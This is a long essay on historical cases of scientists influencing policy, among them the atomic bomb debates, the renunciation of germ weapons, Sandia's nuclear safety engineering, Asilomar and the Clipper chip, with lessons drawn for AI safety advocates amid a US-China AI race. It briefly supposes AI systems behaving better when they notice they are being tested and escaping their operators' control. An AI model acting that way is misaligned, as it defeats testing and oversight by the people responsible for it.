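The second premise has better evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Pete Hegseth's strategy for the Pentagon accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, which also supports the third premise.

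### When rivals would rather be careful

Whether a race leads to recklessness depends on how bad each side thinks losing would be. Suppose two states are building the same AI system, and each can test it before use or skip the tests. The first system in use has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if its builder tested it and a 10% chance if not. If only one state skips the tests, it will certainly be first. Otherwise each has an even chance. Coming first is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The table shows one state's average result for two different values of coming second.

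| Value if the rival is first | Both test | It skips, rival tests | It tests, rival skips | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.6 | 90 | 18 | 54 |
| 90 | 91.2 | 90 | 81 | 85.5 |

If losing is terrible (a value of 20), each state does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Each then ends up with 54, although both would have got 57.6 by testing. If losing is tolerable (a value of 90), each prefers to test as long as it trusts the other to do the same. With these figures, the preference changes when the value of losing passes 87.5.

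An adviser who tells officials that China must not win lowers the value they put on losing, which makes them more likely to skip the tests. A warning about loss of control has the opposite effect. If officials think an untested system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, being the only side to skip the tests is worth only 50, less than the 57.6 from both sides testing, even when losing is terrible. The two effects may partly cancel out when researchers deliver both messages at once, as Mark Beall did.

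Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would give one state decisive power, racing towards it also invites war and loss of control. They conclude that both states have reason to cooperate if they can trust each other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended competition in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that the United States needs a large lead because it could use part of that lead to work on safety. This is sensible if the leader does slow down. But a government that has spent years trying to stay ahead may not want to give up any of its lead, and its rival will try to close the gap in the meantime.

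### Export controls on chips

People who disagree about the race often agree on restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those who want America to win expect the restrictions to preserve its lead. Those worried about losing control of AI want fewer developers to be able to train the most dangerous systems, and want governments to track chips in case a pause is needed.

The policy gained support in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. After the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, lawmakers tried to add new restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions.

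Johnson was willing to restrict what Nvidia sells to China on security grounds, but he did not think Congress was qualified to regulate how American companies develop AI. Researchers who support export controls may therefore gain few votes for domestic safety rules. The controls could also make a race worse, because they give China a stronger reason to build its own chips and less reason to believe that the United States wants to cooperate. Researchers can reduce this risk by also asking for talks with China.

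### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Eleven days after Trump called fear of AI a hoax, his administration announced regular talks with China about the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

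Scott Bessent's description of the talks in November suggests that officials who see AI as a contest can still want to avoid accidents. The US treasury secretary said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, but he hoped they would share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents.

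The talks are weaker evidence that the contest has slowed. Neither Washington nor Beijing promised to delay anything. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in China that month, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Rivals can also talk without slowing down, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline in 1963 but kept building nuclear weapons for decades.

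It is also unclear what advocates contributed. The announcement came after weeks of public warnings, but also after the Hugging Face attack, which gave both governments a practical reason to want a way to call each other.

If one country promptly uses the incident channel to tell the other about an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, even though this reveals a weakness, that will show that a shared fear of accidents can survive the competition. If neither country uses the channel during a serious incident, or if officials cite China when they shorten a safety test, the critics of security talk will have a stronger case. To find out whether researchers' own briefings add to the pressure to shorten testing, someone could brief defence staff on loss of control, mention China to only half of them, and ask each how many months of testing they would accept before deploying a new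 system.

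## What happened when physicists and weapons engineers sought to influence defence policy

American physicists faced many of the choices AI researchers face now after they built the atomic bomb. Some warned officials about an arms race, some thought scientists should stay out of politics, and a large group lobbied Congress and won much of what it wanted. Two later efforts were less public. A biologist helped persuade President Nixon to give up germ weapons in 1969, and engineers at a weapons laboratory spent about 16 years pressing the armed forces to make nuclear bombs less likely to go off by accident. The government owned the technology in all three cases, so nobody had to deal with rival companies selling it.

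### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report for the officials deciding how to use the atomic bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, and argued mostly from American interests. It said that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. It also said that the United States would be at a disadvantage in the arms race that followed, because its people and factories were crowded into a few big cities.

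The argument was meant to persuade officials whether or not they believed in an international agreement to control the bomb. Those who did should avoid a surprise attack, which would destroy the trust an agreement needed, and instead demonstrate the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. Officials who thought an agreement hopeless should keep the bomb hidden for longer, so that America could build a larger lead before anyone else started racing.

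The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. But in the summer of 1945 officials mainly wanted to end the war, and the report was weak on that subject. It questioned whether the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight and didn't explain why a demonstration would work better.

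Four senior physicists who advised the government started from the officials' question. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Their colleagues were Enrico Fermi and the director of the laboratory that designed the bomb, J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee advising the president on the bomb agreed with them five days later, according to an energy department history published by OSTI.

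The four physicists ended by saying they had no special competence in political, social or military problems, though they had just recommended a military action. Oppenheimer applied this disclaimer more strictly to other people, and it mostly restrained those who disagreed with the army. When his colleague Edward Teller considered circulating a petition at Los Alamos that summer, Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure, according to Teller's later account.

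The petition came from Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and served on Franck's committee. He had already given a memorandum to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who refused to show it to President Truman. In a letter of 4 July, Szilard described the petition as based on "purely moral considerations" (*Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, 1945). He expected Truman to decide largely on grounds of expediency, but thought a short petition couldn't deal with those properly.

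Szilard softened the text over several drafts. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers accepted that atomic attacks might be effective. They asked Truman not to order any unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the United States had published in detail.

Truman never saw Leo Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that it go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves held it until August and then sent it to the office of the secretary of war, where an assistant filed it as secret.

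The petition therefore can't show whether a moral appeal would have moved Truman. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the military had already made up its mind. The episode does show how easily an official can stop a message he dislikes when he controls the only legal route. Groves also controlled what the public learned afterwards. Nuclear Secrecy, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes the eight changes the army required before a magazine could print the Franck Report in 1946.

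The petition achieved little and harmed those who signed it. Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence that Szilard had given away secrets, but failed to get it. Lists in the army's files sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", and Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few signatories continued in weapons work. Many couldn't get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do the work.

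AI researchers can warn the public much more easily than Szilard could, since he couldn't legally tell a newspaper that the bomb existed. "Pacing the Frontier" was in the news the day it appeared. Szilard's position was closer to that of employees who know about an unreleased model and may tell only the people their company approves.

### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and on 3 October 1945 Truman gave them a subject by asking Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the army had helped to draft. The bill would have put atomic energy under a powerful commission that military officers could join, and made breaking its secrecy rules punishable by up to ten years in prison. Andrew May, the Kentucky congressman whose committee was considering the bill, scheduled a single day of hearings, with Groves among the witnesses in favour.

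Many of the scientists were furious. The army had gathered them into a few large laboratories during the war, so they already knew one another and could organise quickly. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes telegrams and phone calls between the sites, and an agreement by the end of October to send representatives to Washington, who would meet senators three times a week. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the world needed international control of the bomb.

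The scientists' new national organisation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, had a small office and one secretary. Most of its lobbyists were young. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, counts 23 delegates there in November, only six of them 35 or older. The government's established advisers stayed away, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence thought the May-Johnson bill acceptable.

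The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, a union federation and the women's clubs among the scientists' supporters. May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard testified. Meanwhile, Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator, used a procedural manoeuvre to hold up the bill in the Senate. One of Truman's aides wrote an analysis of the bill's faults, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

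Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, became chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy. The physicist Edward Condon advised the committee, and its members spent weeks learning some nuclear physics. McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December 1945. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The act gave control of atomic energy to five full-time civilian commissioners.

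This was only a partial victory. Frightened by news of a spy case in February, Congress added a military liaison committee and severe penalties for giving away secrets. The scientists had objected to ten years in prison, but the final act allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets in order to injure the United States. The civilian commission also lost physical control of the weapons. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the armed forces held nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, though they still needed the president's authority to use one.

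### Why one effort succeeded and two failed

The scientists pursued three aims in little more than a year, with many of the same people involved.

| Aim | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No surprise atomic attack on Japan | The president, reached through the army | Attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 |
| Civilian control in the United States | Congress and the president | The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 |
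| International control of the bomb | The United States and the Soviet Union | No agreement, and a dead plan by early 1947 |

The physicists' fame after Hiroshima helped them with Congress, but it can't fully explain their success there, because they were just as famous when their campaign for international control of atomic energy failed. Oppenheimer largely shaped the American proposal for international control, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. But the Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs before any inspections began, while America wanted the inspections first, and lobbying in Washington couldn't settle that disagreement.

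Congress had not yet decided on civilian control, and anyone could read the bill. The scientists could explain better than anybody how secrecy would affect research, and they were asking for something the government could deliver alone. An ambitious senator was willing to take over their cause, and their opponents had mishandled the hearings. FAS's *Our History* calls the federation instrumental in passing the law. This is the federation's own account, but the dates support it, since Truman backed the army's bill in October and abandoned it after weeks of the scientists' lobbying. Without Vandenberg's delay, though, the lobbying might have come too late.

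Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits these events well, except that the scientists didn't have a bill of their own ready. They spent the autumn stopping another bill, and McMahon's committee then wrote a replacement.

The biggest difference from AI is that no company stood to lose money. The Atomic Energy Act continued a government monopoly, so Congress only had to choose which part of the government would run it. Nobody had a $50 million fund to spend against McMahon. The scientists also wanted more freedom in their own work, while alignment researchers who want licences or compulsory audits seek new limits on an industry that employs many of them.

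Financial and political troubles had more or less ended the movement by 1950. From 1947 its members had increasing trouble getting security clearances. The House Committee on Un-American Activities investigated Condon, who had taught the senators physics, for associating with alleged spies. Nobody found him guilty of anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. Drueding describes memos in which the movement told its members to separate political opinions from scientific facts.

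### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer tried to influence policy from inside government, and for a while he succeeded. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) describes him as the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons policy for five years after the war. In October 1949 the advisory committee he chaired recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

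In 1954, after a hearing lasting several weeks, the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* calls the proceedings a "humiliating show trial". His enemies used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him, and Teller, whom he had once talked out of campaigning, testified against him. But the commission's majority cited his character and his past contacts with communists, one of which he had lied about to security officers. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

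An inside adviser's influence depends on access that the government can withdraw, even if the adviser is discreet. Oppenheimer had backed the use of the bomb, accepted the army's bill and given his advice on the hydrogen bomb in secret, but he still became vulnerable once powerful officials wanted different advice. Szilard, who ignored official channels whenever he could, suffered relatively little harm, although he had little influence on nuclear policy afterwards. Two cases are limited evidence, and Oppenheimer's lies gave his opponents material they might not have had against somebody else.

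A physicist who lost a clearance couldn't do weapons research anywhere in the country, because the government controlled all of it. An alignment researcher who loses a job at one frontier developer can look for work at another, or at an organisation that tests models, but no outside job restores access to the old employer's unreleased systems.

### Meselson's case against germ weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the American germ weapons programme as a government consultant in 1963. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, he asked an officer why the country wanted such weapons. The officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson came to think their low cost was an excellent reason to get rid of them.

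His case used the military's own way of thinking, and it went roughly like this:

1. America's nuclear weapons could already deter or answer any attack on it, including one with germs.
2. Commanders couldn't rely on germs in battle. Victims take days to fall ill, wind and sunlight change the dose, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own side.
3. Germ weapons therefore added little to American power.
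4. A country too poor to build nuclear weapons could afford germs, and American research would show it how to make them.
5. So the United States had little to gain from developing them, and a lot to lose if other countries copied it.

An officer could accept every step of the argument without thinking germ warfare any more immoral than bombing. The argument also doesn't depend on how well the weapons worked. Army trials at sea in the 1960s cast doubt on the second step, because they suggested that a cloud of germs released from an aircraft could infect people over a very large area. But if the weapons did work, they would be even more valuable to a weak state, and America would have more reason not to pioneer them.

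Meselson first tried a public petition, which he helped organise in 1967. In it, about 5,000 scientists asked President Johnson to review the policy on chemical and biological weapons. The petition drew some attention but didn't change the policy. His opportunity came in January 1969, when Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became Nixon's national security adviser. That spring Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, asked for a full review, and Meselson sent Kissinger papers during it. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence.

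### What else moved Nixon

*A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, describes several causes besides Meselson. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and in July 1969 the public learned of a nerve gas leak at an American base on Okinawa. Neither accident involved germs, but newspapers and members of Congress treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. Other governments were criticising the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Britain had just proposed a treaty to ban germ weapons.

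Nixon could satisfy some of these critics without giving up much, because he kept the tear gas, the herbicides and a large stock of chemical weapons. Many of the Pentagon's civilian staff already doubted that germ weapons were useful, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against America, it would reply with nuclear weapons. This was the first step in Meselson's argument, but Nixon could easily have thought of it himself.

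Meselson's influence is easier to see in the later decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that aren't themselves alive. The November decision had left their status open, and some officials wanted to class them as chemicals and keep them. Meselson wrote another paper arguing against this, and in February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins too. Meselson probably gave officials who were leaning towards renunciation a clear argument and some technical detail. It seems much less likely that he would have persuaded a president who wanted the weapons.

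The renunciation made it easier to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

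The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Franck Report warned in 1945 that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" to control nuclear weapons, and called for inspectors at the mines and a record of every pound of uranium. Germs are much harder to count than uranium, so inspections might have failed too. Some Soviet officials also seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating.

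The violation didn't refute Meselson's argument, which had never depended on Soviet compliance. He thought America, with its nuclear deterrent, was better off without germ weapons whatever Moscow did. But the treaty gave people, including Meselson, false confidence. For years he found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, as the Soviets claimed. In 1992 he led a team that investigated there, and two years later they published strong evidence that the anthrax had come through the air from the military plant.

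Meselson's reasoning applies to some parts of AI policy. An official might agree that the United States shouldn't build an AI tool for designing pathogens, since a thief or a weak enemy would gain more from it than the Pentagon would. The argument works best for specialised, dangerous capabilities with little other use, and works badly for advanced AI in general, which defence officials consider very valuable and companies sell to millions of people. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because the government owned the laboratories and no companies were competing to sell the weapons. A president who renounced superintelligence would still have to stop private developers from building it, and would need some way to check what China was doing.

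### Weapons that must always work and never go off

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico designs the parts that arm and fire American nuclear weapons. Its engineers must meet two requirements, which they call "always" and "never". A weapon must always detonate when the president orders it, and never otherwise, even in a plane crash, a fire or an unauthorised attempt to use it.

Safety and reliability conflict in weapon design because every extra switch that can block an accidental detonation can also stick and block an intended one. A new switch that failed to close once in 200 attempts would cause about five duds if an arsenal of 1,000 weapons were used in a war. A general could read the failure rate in a test report, but he would never see the accidents the switch had prevented.

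The armed forces tended to put making sure the weapons would always work ahead of making sure they would never go off by accident. Deterrence depended on the enemy believing that the weapons would work, and crews on alert had to be ready to take off within minutes. Fitting new parts to old weapons took them out of service for a time and used money that the services would rather spend on new ones. Besides, none of the accidents had caused a nuclear explosion.

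The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion was weak evidence that the US arsenal was safe, because a dangerous arsenal could easily have had the same record. The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been 0.99^32, or about 72%. This is only an illustration, since the real chances varied and some of the accidents didn't involve a complete weapon.

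An accident in January 1961 particularly worried Sandia. A bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps that should have happened only over a target. In a secret 1969 memo, Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a stray current could easily have defeated the switch.

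### Peurifoy's campaign

Robert Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973. Eric Schlosser tells his story in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons accidents. Peurifoy's colleagues had been heating and crushing weapon parts to see how they failed. They found that a circuit board, which normally insulates, can conduct electricity once a fire has charred it. Current could then bypass the switches meant to stop it.

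The engineers' remedy was to put the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that blocked stray electricity. Electricity could pass through it only by way of a "strong link", a tough switch that closed only when it received a pattern of electrical pulses that an accident was extremely unlikely to produce. The barrier also contained a "weak link", a part that the weapon needed to detonate and that failed at a lower temperature than the switch. A fire would therefore disable the weapon before it could destroy the switch.

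In November 1974 Sandia, with Peurifoy's strong support, sent a formal letter to the government agency that owned the weapons, recommending that the government modify or retire the older bombs that aircraft carried on alert. The Pentagon accepted the new design for new weapons, and the first bomb to have it entered service in 1977. But the Pentagon kept postponing work on the old ones. In September 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The same week a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas, killing an airman and throwing its warhead out of the silo.

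Peurifoy's persistence doesn't seem to have ruined his career, since he kept his job and later became a vice-president of the laboratory. The main loss was time. For about 16 years he and his colleagues presented good evidence in secret to the people responsible, while thousands of the older weapons stayed in use.

Outside pressure came in 1990. In May the Washington Post reported on the safety problems, and in June Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, stopped bombers on alert from carrying one of the missiles that most worried Peurifoy. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole arsenal. Their report in December largely confirmed what Sandia's engineers had been saying. It found that only a little over half of the weapons had the modern safety system. New computer models also showed that the risk of an accidental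 nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than previously thought.

The panel was independent of the armed forces but well connected in government. Foster had been the Pentagon's head of research, all three members had security clearances, and a committee that controlled the defence budget had asked for their report. It also helped that the Cold War was ending, because ensuring that the weapons would always work seemed less urgent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert altogether and began to withdraw many of the smaller weapons, which removed much of the danger without the need for new safety switches.

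Sandia's two requirements describe fairly well what a commander would want from an AI system: it should always carry out a lawful order and never act without one. But Sandia's engineers could burn a circuit board to see how it failed, whereas an AI system may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. The engineers also never asked for a say in when the president used the weapons, unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Their experience suggests that new safety features will be easier to add to the next model than to systems already in use. It may be impossible to add them to open-weight models after release.

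Competition could help or hurt AI researchers' efforts to get safety measures adopted. Sandia had one customer, and when that customer rejected a safer bomb, the engineers had no other buyer. A researcher whose stop control doesn't interest the Pentagon can offer it to a hospital or a bank, but a company that adds it may lose business to a faster rival. Sandia never lost business that way. AI also has nothing quite like the Drell panel yet. The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 work on terms they negotiated with the companies, whereas Drell and his colleagues reported to a committee that could refuse to pay for an unsafe weapon.

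## What happened when biologists, cryptographers and climate scientists entered policy

Private laboratories and businesses used gene splicing, encryption and fossil fuels, and some had a lot to gain or lose from government decisions. The physicists had never had to argue with companies that sold the bomb. Biologists in the 1970s mostly got the rules they asked for. In the 1990s, cryptographers and the software industry helped defeat a government plan. Climate scientists came to agree almost completely, but American politicians divided by party over what to do about their findings.

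### The pause on recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students mentioned the plan at a workshop in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Biologists usually worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might carry tumour genes into people. Berg could not rule this out and put the work on hold.

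Other laboratories carried on, and in 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues gave *E. coli* a new gene for antibiotic resistance. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published the following July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

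Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signatories, so they were asking their rivals to join them in a delay. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to end the pause on certain conditions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out those conditions. Most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. For the safest work, this meant laboratory coats and no eating at the bench. The riskiest permitted work needed airlocks, showers and bacteria that tests had shown could not grow outside the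 laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. One level of precaution required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines weren't law, but a university that ignored them could lose its grants.

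### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and left biological weapons, genetic changes to people and commercial profits off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this set a pattern in which officials treated genetic engineering as a technical matter, so biologists seemed the natural people to govern it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff complained at the time that the NIH had a conflict of interest, because it would be regulating research that it also funded.

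Berg later replied that the meeting had little time and that the other uses were still speculative. This is a good defence of a four-day conference, because participants who could not agree unanimously even about safety were unlikely to have settled the ethics of altering human genes.

That defence is weaker for what came afterwards, because the NIH then had years to widen the discussion. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, made the NIH add members of the public to its advisory committee. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, feared they wouldn't understand the science. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he came to support the change because it calmed the political argument.

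### The city council and the Senate

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's planned gene-splicing laboratory. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the council voted five to four at a second hearing on 7 July for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council later extended the moratorium by four months.

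The council also set up a board of residents, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury. They agreed that the research should go ahead under rules adapted from the NIH's. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the council adopted their recommendations in February 1977 and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban.

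Harvard's biologists resented the delay, especially when a team in California made a discovery they thought they could have pursued themselves. But the city's rules, unlike the NIH's, also covered privately funded laboratories, so companies knew what Cambridge would require. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists now credit the hearings with making the city a centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but the rules evidently didn't drive them away.

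Many biologists were much less willing to accept a federal law. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an 11-member national commission, including six non-biologists, to license laboratories and set safety standards. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, brought together more than two dozen scientific groups to resist it (Fields, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*). Halvorson said the bill would create an expensive bureaucracy and give laypeople too much authority. He also said four years of experiments had shown no increase in the bacteria's ability to cause disease. The Senate's report put the commission's first-year cost at about $3.6 million, so the groups probably cared more about control than expense.

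Halvorson's groups could accept most of a House bill that left regulation with the health department and gave researchers a substantial place on local safety committees. Harvard wanted the federal standards to override local ones, which would stop another city from doing what Cambridge had done. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA and hired a lobbyist. AI companies that want Congress to override state laws now make much the same argument about conflicting rules.

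According to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm joined the campaign against the strictest provisions. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in late September 1977, which The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credits to the scientists' lobbying. Another obstacle, according to Chira, was that many influential senators wanted federal rules to override local ones and Kennedy did not. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and none became law.

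The scientists kept control of their field, but Fredrickson describes about five years of anger between biologists and the public. The Harvard Crimson reported that junior staff at Harvard risked their careers if they objected to senior colleagues' research, and that one biologist, Ursula Goodenough, dropped out of the debate because she felt "very pressured". According to Distillations, Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that the pause had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to decide again.

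The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, complained that the NIH was weakening the rules without a programme to find out how dangerous the experiments were. The Asilomar statement had asked for that research. Three decades of research produced no accidental epidemic, which suggests the early fears were exaggerated, although the precautions may have prevented some accidents.

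### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but still let the police listen with legal authority. Two telephones scramble a call with a session key, a secret number used only for that call. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that each device would send an encrypted copy of this key at the start of every communication. Government agencies would hold what they needed to unlock the copy, an arrangement called key escrow.

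Matt Blaze worked at Bell Laboratories, part of AT&T, which was about to sell telephones containing the chip. While testing prototype hardware in 1994, he found that a user could defeat the access mechanism. The receiving device checked that the copy of the key was genuine, but the check had only 65,536 possible values. A computer could try false copies until one passed. The call would then go through with strong encryption, and the police would recover a useless key.

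NIST (1994), the government standards agency that had helped develop the plan, answered on 2 June that the technology still met its basic objective and that nobody had to use it. That was true, but it didn't help the government's case. People with something to hide could get around the chip or buy another product. Law-abiding customers had little reason to want a telephone that the government could unlock, and hardly anyone outside government bought one.

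Blaze's result was unusually persuasive because other engineers could repeat it, whatever they thought of him or of wiretapping.

### An alliance with the software industry

The government also classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of combinations, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

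American software firms feared losing foreign customers to competitors with stronger products, and civil-liberties groups wanted to protect private messages. The cryptographers could tell both groups, and Congress, how weak the permitted products were. In November 1995 a software trade association paid for a one-day meeting at which Blaze and six other experts prepared a report recommending keys of at least 75 bits. Inside Sources' *The Battle Over Encryption Backdoors Started in the 90s* (2015) also lists politicians of both parties as part of the alliance.

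When the US government eased its export controls on encryption in 1996, firms that wanted to export 56-bit products still had to promise to build in a way of recovering keys. The government didn't let companies sell ordinary consumer products with keys of any length to most of the world until January 2000, and it still required a single review first. Hagemann, in *The Crypto Wars Are Here Again*, nevertheless treats the 1996 easing as the effective end of the dispute.

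It is hard to say how much of this the cryptographers achieved, because foreign competition was also growing and a federal appeals court held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech. The companies also had more money and better access to Congress than any professor. But the companies had an obvious commercial interest, and the experts gave members of Congress a reason to believe that the restrictions made customers less safe. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, faced worse consequences than Blaze did. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years after his free encryption program spread abroad, then dropped the case without charging him.

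Like the campaigners against AI preemption, the members of this alliance only had to agree on what to stop. Alignment researchers who want compulsory audits or licences don't have that advantage.

### From L0pht to "Hack the Pentagon"

On 19 May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, testified to a U.S. Senate committee. The Senate's *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998) lists them under names such as Mudge, Space Rogue and Weld Pond. They wanted the government and software companies to take security flaws seriously, and said they could take down the whole internet in half an hour, CNNfn reported.

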